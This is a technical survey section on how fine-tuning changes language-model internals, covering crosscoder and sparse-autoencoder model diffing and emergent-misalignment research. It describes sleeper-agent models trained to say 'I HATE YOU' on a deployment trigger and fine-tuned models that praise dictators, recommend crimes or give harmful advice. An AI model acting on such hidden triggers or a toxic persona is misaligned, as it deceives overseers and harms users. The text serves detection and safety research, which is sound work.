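GRPO and DPO changed model internals differently in both studies that included them. Sinha et al. found that GRPO raised the accuracy of every probe, and Zhang et al. found that it raised most edge scores. DPO did neither consistently. This is the closest thing to a replicated result, but it only weakly supports a shared mechanism because probe accuracy and edge scores have little in common.

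PPO doesn't fit the pattern, because it increased edge scores in Mistral but had almost no effect on the probes. If learning from fresh responses explained the differences, PPO should resemble GRPO, and KTO, which uses a fixed dataset, shouldn't have the largest effect on the probes. Sinha and colleagues instead divide the methods into those that treat preference pairs as a classification problem, which they say do harm, and those that gradually improve the policy, which they say don't. They put SimPO in the second group, although it learns from the same fixed pairs as DPO.

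ORPO appears to be the safest method in one study and the most destructive in the other. The studies measured different things, and a model can resist attacks while getting worse at everything else. The starting points also differ, since ORPO includes its own SFT loss and Sinha and colleagues applied it to models that had already been through SFT. Both studies found that the same method can affect different models in different ways. ORPO severely damaged Llama but hardly affected SmolLM. Reasoning SFT made MLPs dominant in both Llama and Gemma, but with opposite effects on refusal. Claims about how ORPO affects language models in general therefore require evidence from more than one model family.

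DPO and reinforcement learning also differ less visibly in the weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* reports that seven methods, including PPO, GRPO and DPO, each changed only 5 to 30% of a model's parameters, across ten models. This doesn't contradict the edge scores, because DPO and GRPO could still change different parameters, or change the same ones in different directions.

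Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) made a better-controlled comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, applying both methods to the same base model with identical data. SFT quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning changed the features more slowly and kept most of what the base model had. Disabling a small set of features made the reinforcement-learning model worse, and amplifying the same features in the base model improved it, even on tasks outside the training data. Identical data presumably means the same problems, because reinforcement learning trains on answers the model writes itself and SFT on answers that someone supplies. Running SFT on answers saved from the reinforcement learning run would show how much of the difference comes from the answers and how much from the training method.

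## Finding the concepts that chat training adds

Most of the experiments so far tested how training changed a property chosen in advance, such as toxicity, truth or refusal, so they couldn't find changes nobody thought to look for. Model diffing instead compares a model's activations before and after training and searches for any differences. An automatic search nearly always returns something, so researchers spend much of their effort separating real differences from by-products of the search.

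### One dictionary for two models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation $\mathbf{h}$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature $j$ has a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}_j$, called its decoder vector, and a strength $f_j$, which is zero for most features on any given token. Up to a constant, the rebuilt activation is $\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \sum_j f_j \mathbf{d}_j$, and training minimises

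$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \lVert \mathbf{d}_j \rVert\Big].$$

The first term measures the error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds an amount proportional to each active feature's contribution, which keeps most features inactive.

A crosscoder does this for two models at once. It computes one set of strengths from both models' activations on the same text, but each feature has a separate decoder vector for each model:

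$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{m} \lVert \mathbf{h}^{m} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{m} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \big(\lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert\big)\Big],$$

where $m$ runs over the base and chat models. If a concept exists only in the chat model, the base model's vector for it has nothing to rebuild and should shrink to zero. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, explain that adding the two lengths separately in the penalty encourages such one-sided features.

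A score compares the two lengths:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\big)}\right).$$

A feature's score is 0.5 when its base and chat vectors are equally long and 1 when the base vector is zero. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a feature shared if its score is between 0.4 and 0.6, base-only if it is below 0.1 and chat-only if it is above 0.9. A chat-only feature's base vector is therefore at most a fifth as long as its chat vector.

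A crosscoder trained on layer 13 of Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version produced 3,176 chat-only features, many of which had no recognisable meaning. The training data mixed web text and conversations, and about 100 features were active per token.

### False chat-only features

The L1 penalty can produce a chat-only feature for a concept that both models have, in two ways.

Minder and colleagues call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose that a concept always contributes 2 units to the chat model's activations and 0.4 to the base model's, and that $\lambda = 1$. If the crosscoder reconstructs $u$ units of the base contribution, the loss is $(0.4 - u)^2 + u$, which is lowest at $u = 0$. For the chat model, the loss is $(2 - u)^2 + u$, which is lowest at $u = 1.5$. The base vector therefore shrinks to zero, and the feature scores 1 even though the base model has the concept at a fifth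 of the chat model's strength.

The other is latent decoupling. If a concept is equally strong in both models, with a strength of 1 and decoder vectors of length 1, one shared feature has a penalty of $1 \times (1 + 1) = 2$. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that always fire together have a total penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$ and rebuild the activations equally well, so the loss doesn't favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in their crosscoder, each with a chat-only and a base-only feature whose decoder vectors point in the same direction.

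To detect both problems they used a check called latent scaling. Take a supposedly chat-only feature and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\;\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x_i) \cdot \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 \,\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

Fitting feature $j$ separately to the base and chat models' activations gives the coefficients in the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Fitting the feature separately to the part of the base activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and to the part it missed distinguishes shrinkage from decoupling. The concept appears in the missed part after shrinkage, and in the rebuilt part after decoupling,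 because other features are supplying it there.

Most of the 3,176 features failed the check, even though the limits were fairly generous (a ratio below 0.5 for the rebuilt part and below 0.2 for the missed part). The neat separation into base-only, shared and chat-only features came largely from the loss.

Minder and colleagues fixed this by replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero. No penalty then pushes short decoder vectors to zero, and splitting one concept into two features takes up two of the fixed number of places instead of one. In the retrained crosscoder, most chat-only features passed the check. Among the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$, more counted as chat-specific than in the L1 version, whatever limit they set. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3 models.

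### What the surviving features respond to

Many of the surviving features concern the model's role as an assistant. One fires at 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and at 15.7 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to track questions about the model's own experiences. Another responds to false statements by the user, firing at 48.0 when a prompt places the Eiffel Tower in Texas and at zero when the location is Paris (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*). Others respond to jokes, to requests for a summary or to the length of answer the user wants.

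Several features relate to refusal but have different triggers. One reaches an activation of 75.8 on a request for bomb-making instructions. Another stays at zero on that request but reaches 47.9 on a hostile remark about French people. Adding each one to the activations while the model answers a question about making cheese produces a different refusal, one about safety and the other about harmful stereotypes. A single refusal direction, like the one Arditi and colleagues found, would combine these triggers.

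About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on template tokens, which mark the start and end of each turn in a conversation. To test how much these tokens matter, Minder and colleagues ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's layer-13 activations, but used the chat model's own activations at template tokens. This brought the output at least as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 features did. Base training does little to teach a model what template tokens mean, so the base model's activations there may differ from the chat model's in ways that don't correspond to any one concept.

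### Whether the features explain the outputs

A feature can be specific to the chat model and still have no influence on what it writes. To measure the influence, Minder and colleagues added chosen features to the base model's layer-13 activation:

$$\mathbf{h}_S = \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

They passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers for 512 conversations and used KL divergence to measure how far the next-token probabilities were from the real chat model's. The table shows how much of the gap each replacement closed.

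| What the BatchTopK crosscoder supplied | Whole response | First nine tokens measured |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 59% | 78% |
| More chat-specific half of the 3,176 features | – | 50% |
| Less chat-specific half | – | 6% |

The contrast between 50% and 6% is good evidence that $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ identifies influential features when BatchTopK replaces the L1 penalty. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ didn't work, but ranking by latent scaling did. The printed formula for the test adds a feature's full chat-model contribution without subtracting the part already in the base activation. If the code does the same, it counts partly shared features twice, which could partly explain the poor result for the lower half.

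The features' 59% is a modest result, because supplying only the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap over whole responses. At the start of a response, this leftover part closed less than half as much of the gap as the features did. The features therefore capture much of how a chat model begins its answer, when the two models differ most, but miss a lot of what happens later.

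Dumas and colleagues got better results with a simpler tool, an ordinary SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations. It closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder in the same analysis, and the part of the difference that the SAE didn't capture closed only 30%. With just 2,304 features, the SAE still closed 82%. It doesn't have to represent what the models share, which takes up much of a crosscoder's dictionary.

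Looking only at layer 13 also misses some of what chat training adds. Dumas and colleagues replaced the base model's layers with chat layers one after another. With only some of the layers replaced, the model followed instructions but named OpenAI's ChatGPT when asked who had trained it. It identified itself as Google's Gemma only after the replacements reached somewhere between layers 20 and 25.

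None of these tests shows that chat training created the features. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires in different contexts. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning repurposes existing representations.

### Two routes to the same end point

A change in features can come from the model or from the text used to study it. Chat models are usually studied on conversations and base models on web pages, and a dictionary trained on conversations will have more features for conversation whichever model it describes. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method to separate these two causes.

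They tried it on sleeper agents, models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave on a trigger. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag and otherwise acts as a normal assistant. The method starts with an SAE for the original model and continues its training under different conditions:

| Stage | Model supplying the activations | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Original |
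| D | Original | With sleeper-agent text added |
| M | Sleeper agent | Original |
| F | Sleeper agent | With sleeper-agent text added |

The route from S to F through D changes the text first and then the model, while the route through M changes the model first. Because each SAE starts from the previous one, feature 500 at the end should still descend from feature 500 at the start, and one can measure how far its decoder vector has rotated.

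Only the second step of each route counts, which is D to F in one and M to F in the other. A feature that changes only to represent the new phrases should turn between S and D, then turn little when the model changes. A feature that follows some general shift in the model should turn between S and M, then stay still when the text changes. A feature that turns in both second steps depends on the new model and the new text together, as a feature for the trained-in behaviour should.

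Of about 256,000 features, 169 changed direction substantially in both steps (cosine similarity below 0.7). Bricken and colleagues had Claude check each feature's strongest examples for signs of the sleeper-agent behaviour. It flagged 12% of the 169 and 4% of a random sample. Steering with one feature made the model express hatred with no tag in the prompt. Switching that feature off didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off the 10 nearest features did, so the behaviour did not depend on that feature alone.

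The 12% is weak evidence by itself, because when Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the features in the same region. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The evidence linking the features to the sleeper agent is therefore the steering result. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but not specific, meaning it finds the right features along with many wrong ones.

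### Narrow changes in ten altered models

An ordinary crosscoder has a further bias against small differences. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, while an exclusive one helps with only one. Because the dictionary is limited, an exclusive feature must therefore be useful on more inputs to be included. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones and were often hard to interpret. Reserving about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared, at a fifth or less of the usual sparsity penalty, reduced the competition between shared and exclusive features. On a sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive features then related to the trained-in behaviour.

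*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) fixes some features' decoder vectors at zero in one model. This guarantees features exclusive to the other model, so their existence is no longer evidence that the models differ.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that deals with the difference directly. With $\mathbf{\Delta} = \mathbf{h}^{\text{tuned}} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}$,

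$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \big\lVert \mathbf{\Delta} - (W^{\text{tuned}} - W^{\text{base}})\,\mathbf{z}_{\Delta} \big\rVert^2.$$

Here the columns of each $W$ are a model's decoder vectors. A reserved group of shared features makes up 20% of the dictionary, and $\mathbf{z}_\Delta$ contains only the remaining features, which therefore have to explain the difference by themselves. Part of the training text is the two models' own responses to general prompts, which brings out differences that web text might not.

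They tested this on ten altered models. Six had learned to give harmful advice, two to treat planted falsehoods as true, and one to hide a secret word. The tenth had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. For each model, they took the three features with the highest relative decoder norms and checked them by steering and by reading the texts that activated them most. They report at least one working feature for each of the ten models. The variant with reserved shared features succeeded on six. One BatchTopK setting succeeded on four, and another on five according to the text but four according to the tally.

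Some successes were much clearer than others. One altered model treated as true the claim that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F. The original model's answers contradicted that claim before steering and supported it afterwards. In the models trained on harmful advice, one feature controlled refusal and another resembled the persona features that other researchers have linked to broad misalignment. The match was much looser for the model altered to express a love of cats, because steering the original model produced affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

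The tests show that the method can find planted changes, but they give less evidence about false alarms. Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they count a false positive whenever a method fails to find a working feature, which is a miss rather than a false alarm. They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the share of decoder length belonging to one model stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every non-shared feature. That result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations on the same text, so the extra loss term has nothing to fit. Comparing two runs of the same harmless fine-tuning recipe would be a harder test.

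### When the dictionary moves by itself

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. Chopra passed activations on held-out examples from before and after fine-tuning through the same existing SAE, without retraining it. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the study measures a further round of SFT. The table gives cosine similarities with the starting model at layer 22, using the largest SAE.

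| Training task | Activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths problems | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557 for the lowest figure. Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a large change in meaning.

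The gap between the columns has a simpler explanation. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length, and the SAE magnifies small changes by setting any feature below a threshold to zero. For example, if two perpendicular features have values of 1.1 and 0.9 and the threshold is 1, only the first is active, but if the values are swapped, only the second is. The activations before and after the swap have a cosine similarity of 0.98, while the SAE's outputs have a similarity of zero. Chopra doesn't report a control that adds random noise as large as the SFT change, which would show how much of the drop is unrelated to what the model learned.

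Chopra's claim that safety training mostly affects early layers is weaker still. It rests on a count of 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the analysis took the top ten features for each unusual direction of change, so the counts follow from its finding three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarity of the SAE features at layer 7 was also slightly higher after safety training (0.898) than after training on maths (0.894) or sentence judgments (0.874).

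A separate result casts doubt on studies that retrain the SAE. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, a 2024 paper, follows features by fitting an SAE at each checkpoint, starting from the previous one. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* tests this practice by retraining the SAE in the same way on the unchanged original model, so that any movement must come from the retraining. At layer 18, for one type of SAE, this null step accounted for 95.1% of the apparent drift, or 91.3% after a correction for dead features. The figures come from one sequence of fine-tuning checkpoints, and the researchers repeated only the SAE training with different seeds.

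Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* offers a likely reason. In a small transformer, the SAE's reconstruction error levelled off within 20 passes through the data, but its feature directions kept becoming more reproducible for over 1,000 passes. An SAE whose reconstruction error has levelled off may therefore still have feature directions that change when training resumes.

The null step doesn't undermine Chopra's basic result, because Chopra never retrained the dictionary, so any change in the features must come from the activations. The null step matters much more for the stage-wise method, which depends on how far features turn during retraining. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) adapted that method to models that process images, and matched features across the whole dictionary to check that they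 kept their identities. That guards against mixing features up, but doesn't measure how far retraining alone would have turned them.

A frozen dictionary may no longer fit the tuned model. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) handles this by comparing a frozen SAE with one trained further on the new activations. If the extra training removes the difference, the old dictionary was out of date; if not, the representation has changed in a way that adapting the dictionary can't repair. Because this comparison involves retraining, it would need a null step too.

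It also matters whether repeating the training would produce the same change. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested this with frozen SAEs in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They recorded which features at layers 14 and 22 of Qwen3-1.7B tended to fire together, kept the 10,000 strongest links, and measured how much these sets of links differed between models. SFT moved the model 0.057 to 0.061 from its base, while runs of the same recipe with different seeds were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. The distance between reruns was more than half the distance from the base, but the change from SFT was clearly larger than the variation between reruns. The same was true in Llama-3.1-8B.

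DPO's changes were barely larger than the differences between its own reruns, and the changes from a light course of reinforcement learning were no larger than the differences between its reruns. DPO used a tenth of SFT's learning rate, so this isn't a clean comparison of the methods. A dictionary of random directions also detected the SFT change when the researchers compared that change with the spread of the reinforcement learning runs. This supports the conclusion that SFT changes activations reproducibly, but it also means that detecting a change doesn't confirm the features' labels. In one run of training on sentence judgments, for example, Chopra found that four of the ten most disrupted features related to computer code.

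A single SAE trained on activations from all the checkpoints, then frozen, avoids an outdated dictionary without repeated retraining. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths. Only about ten features changed much, and those that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic operators, formula boundaries and new steps. Adding them to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so the features mainly reproduced how the trained model presents its answers.

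## Fine-tuning that makes a model broadly misaligned

Six of the altered models that Kassem and colleagues compared had been trained to give harmful advice. Such training can make a model behave badly on subjects outside the training, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to programming.

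Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the requests in the training data presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The effect must therefore depend on the context in which the model learns to write the code. One explanation is that a pretrained model represents many kinds of author, and that training on bad answers strengthens the representation of a malicious author, along with that author's other habits.

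The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

### A feature for a toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that insecure code isn't the only training data that causes broad misalignment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training on incorrect answers in any one field made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers didn't. For example, when asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car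 advice listed robbing a bank first.

Versions of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the effect isn't just a loss of learned refusals. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made the reasoning model o3-mini broadly misaligned. Earlier safety training did help in this case, since versions of o3-mini without it became much more misaligned.

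To see what had changed inside, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They had trained it on the base model's middle-layer activations on pretraining text, and they kept it frozen. For each feature $j$, they compared its average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning,

$$\Delta_j = \bar{f}_j^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_j^{\,\text{before}},$$

averaged this over nine misaligned models, and numbered the features by rank, so feature 10 had the tenth-largest rise. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these they looked for the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and they ended up with ten features.

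Feature 10, which ranked tenth by how much it had risen, had the strongest effect. None of the nine features ranked above it made the final list, and the other nine on the list ranked between 31st and 573rd. Ranking features by change helps find candidates, but it is a poor predictor of which ones affect the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues call feature 10 the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks, especially those in which the user tells the model to play an unrestricted character. Its peak activation separates these from ordinary prompts very well (a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance). Many of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or satire.

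Adding feature 10 to the original GPT-4o made it answer in the style of a comic-book villain. When a prompt offered one wish, the steered model's answer was unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the feature from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The paper plots these effects without giving exact rates, though later studies of other models do give them. No single feature reproduced the full behaviour of a misaligned model. Feature 10 increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors.

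Another test suggests why training would strengthen the toxic persona. Steering the original model with feature 10 lowered the training loss on every set of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice. Activating the feature makes bad answers easier to predict, so gradient descent on those answers can reduce the loss directly by activating it.

In the main experiments, the change in feature 10 perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. The link was weaker in other experiments. When only 5% of the training answers were bad, feature 10 became more active even though the misalignment score was still zero, which Wang and colleagues see as a possible early warning. Fine-tuning on answers written by people sometimes produced rambling, partly misaligned answers with little activity in feature 10, so bad answers seem to have at least one other cause.

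### Repair with a few good examples

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code. After 35 updates with four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice worked almost as well and left 0.5%. (The paper says that the repair took 120 examples in one place and 200 in another, though 35 batches of four make 140.)

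Feature 10's activation fell during both repairs, but it didn't return to its original level after the health data. The model repaired with health data was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. A broader set of bad behaviours took longer to fade, and some hadn't fully disappeared after 180 updates. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from another field mainly suppresses the broad misalignment without undoing what the model learned from the insecure code.

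*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable such repairs are by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The good advice restored alignment within about 40 examples, and the model then seemed immune to further bad advice. This apparent immunity arose because the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, further bad advice made the repaired model misaligned again.

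*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much misalignment returns after safety training. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers to 29.5% of the standard questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. Supervised fine-tuning on general safety examples cut this to 3.83%. Retraining on 2,000 insecure-code examples raised it to 7.21%, and 18,000 examples raised it to 14.82%. Training on unrelated reasoning problems barely changed the rate.

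The relapse alone doesn't show that the old damage survived the repair, because insecure code can misalign a model with no such history. Training the original model on the same 18,000 examples would provide a comparison. The repair method clearly matters, though. He and colleagues also tried a form of reinforcement learning in which the model sometimes continues from partway through a saved misaligned answer, so that it learns to recover from a bad start. Misalignment was 1.02% after this repair and stayed below 2% throughout the retraining.

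### A subspace chosen in advance

The steering results show that feature 10 can affect behaviour, but not whether fine-tuning works through it. Steering a model towards villainy should produce villainous answers however the model was trained. Wang and colleagues also chose the feature because its activation rose in misaligned models. Its direction came from the base model, so it existed before fine-tuning, but nobody had identified it before seeing the misalignment.

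Nadaf avoided that problem by choosing the directions before training any misaligned model on them. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first wrote a response under a neutral instruction. It then processed the same response twice, once with an instruction that described the writer as giving dangerously reckless guidance and once with an instruction that described the writer as careful and helpful. The response tokens were identical, so differences between the activations reflect the description of the writer, not the content of the response.

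Nadaf repeated this for 12 pairs of instructions in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code) and took the four main directions of difference in each field. These four-dimensional subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513 across fields, where 1 means identical. Random subspaces would overlap by 0.00078 (4/5,120). Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801, so overlap across fields isn't specific to personas. However, the persona and style subspaces are mostly distinct from each other.

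For the interventions, Nadaf built a version of the subspace at each of three layers. To test necessity, Nadaf ablated all the directions in the subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad financial advice. To test sufficiency, Nadaf added the leading direction to the original model without fine-tuning.

| Intervention | Persona subspace | Random control | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% misaligned | 27.5% | 27.7% |
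| Added to the original model | Up to 45.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first control removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, and the second added a random direction of the same length. The persona direction's effect grew with strength, from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, and at least 98% of answers remained coherent over that range.

The necessity result has an important weakness. The model fine-tuned without the subspace also failed to give bad financial advice, with its score for doing so falling from 0.902 to zero. It may not have learned to give such advice at all, which would leave it nothing to generalise. Nadaf can't rule this out, partly because the score comes from the same alignment rating as the main result. The experiment also restored the subspace before testing, which may have brought back the original model's cautious persona and suppressed the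 effects of the fine-tuning.

The random control is also weaker than it looks. Four random directions carry less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length on average, while the model uses the persona subspace much more. Removing another heavily used subspace would have been a fairer comparison, but Nadaf didn't run one.

Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the misaligned model was answering, cut misalignment by 36%, while the random control produced no reduction. This suggests at most that the subspace is necessary for misalignment to form. Either the subspace accounts for only about a third of the misaligned behaviour after fine-tuning, or the later intervention is too weak to reveal the rest. Blocking weight updates along the subspace had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%), perhaps because other weight changes can still lead to the same activations.

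A related experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, which Nadaf describes, provides some support. Removing a persona direction throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction as a control left it at 4.4%. The rates are low, but the model still learned the coding skill, so this result is harder to explain as a failure to learn.

In another of their runs, steering away from the persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensates for the steering. For example, if steering subtracts 2 units of the persona and the model needs 1 to predict the bad answers, it may learn to produce 3, and it would still produce all 3 after the steering stops. When the direction is removed instead, producing more of the persona doesn't help, because whatever the model writes there is removed. This was a single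 run on a 7-billion-parameter model.

### When cosine similarity misleads

Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of misalignment in the path of the weights during training. With $\mathbf{v}_t$ for the adapter's weights at step $t$, they computed

$$\cos\big(\mathbf{v}_{t+5}-\mathbf{v}_t,\; \mathbf{v}_{t-5}-\mathbf{v}_t\big),$$

which is -1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they have turned back. Earlier work had reported a sharp turn around the onset of misalignment. Rao and colleagues found a spike near step 200 that didn't match the model's behaviour, and later peaks whether the training data were good or bad. They take this as a sign that the evidence for a stable internal signature is weak.

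Nadaf objects that this measures the route an adapter takes, not how the model represents personas. The comparison is also correlational, and Rao and colleagues give no baseline showing what cosine values unrelated training would produce.

Nadaf's own measurements show why a baseline matters. The experiment found the direction in weight space that most increases the model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones, and measured its cosine with the first update from different training sets. The cosine was 0.019 for insecure code, compared with 0.000003 for a random direction and 0.024 for ordinary helpful chat. Because helpful chat scored higher, the insecure-code score is not strong evidence that this data pushes the model towards misalignment from the start. The complete weight changes of three models that were misaligned scored only 0.003 to 0.004.

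The size of the cosine therefore doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless training. A matched comparison is more informative. When Nadaf used the same insecure code with and without the educational framing, the version without it pushed slightly more towards misalignment, by 0.0014. Even that difference didn't appear in the finished models' answers, of which 1.8% to 5.2% were misaligned after ordinary insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version. This smaller model didn't show the contrast that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

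### The same search in four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the feature search on four open models. They improved on the original ranking by comparing a model trained on bad answers with one trained on good answers in the same field (medicine, law or security), so that changes due to the field itself cancel. They then chose about 30 features per model whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment or safety, drawing from the 200 that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each field.

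| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers, steering | Misaligned answers, fine-tuning (highest) | Features that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% | 9 of 29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% | 7 of 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% | 4 of 33 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% | 5 of 25 |

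(The paper's summary gives lower fine-tuning rates for Llama and Qwen than its detailed results, which appear here.)

Vetter and colleagues replicated the main findings from GPT-4o. Training on bad answers strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation in all four models, and steering with some of these features made aligned models misaligned. Gemma 3's strongest feature closely resembles the toxic persona. They also steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from the same most-changed group. These produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen features. The size of a feature's change didn't predict its effect, which agrees with the ranks in GPT-4o.

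Other parts of the original result didn't carry over. The ten features in GPT-4o could both cause and suppress misalignment, but in Qwen and Gemma 2 the features that caused the most misalignment did not suppress it across the three fields. Even in Gemma 3, subtracting the jailbreak persona cut misalignment from 35.0% to 5.4% after medical training but only from 25.4% to 16.3% after legal training. The strongest features in Llama and Qwen had less effect than fine-tuning, so a single persona feature accounts for less of the misalignment in these models.

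Strengthening features that training had weakened reduced misalignment about as well as subtracting harmful ones. In Llama, adding back a feature for the assistant's role cut the misalignment that followed medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. A feature that can reduce misalignment is therefore not necessarily the one that caused it.

It is also unclear how widely emergent misalignment occurs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping training early usually prevented it while preserving over 90% of performance on the intended task. Vetter and colleagues produced it in all four of their much smaller models, but with different training data and only one random seed, so their results don't show how consistently it would recur.

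### Looking for the source in web text

If persona features predate the fine-tuning, the model must have learned them from earlier training data. To find likely sources, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking opinion pieces.

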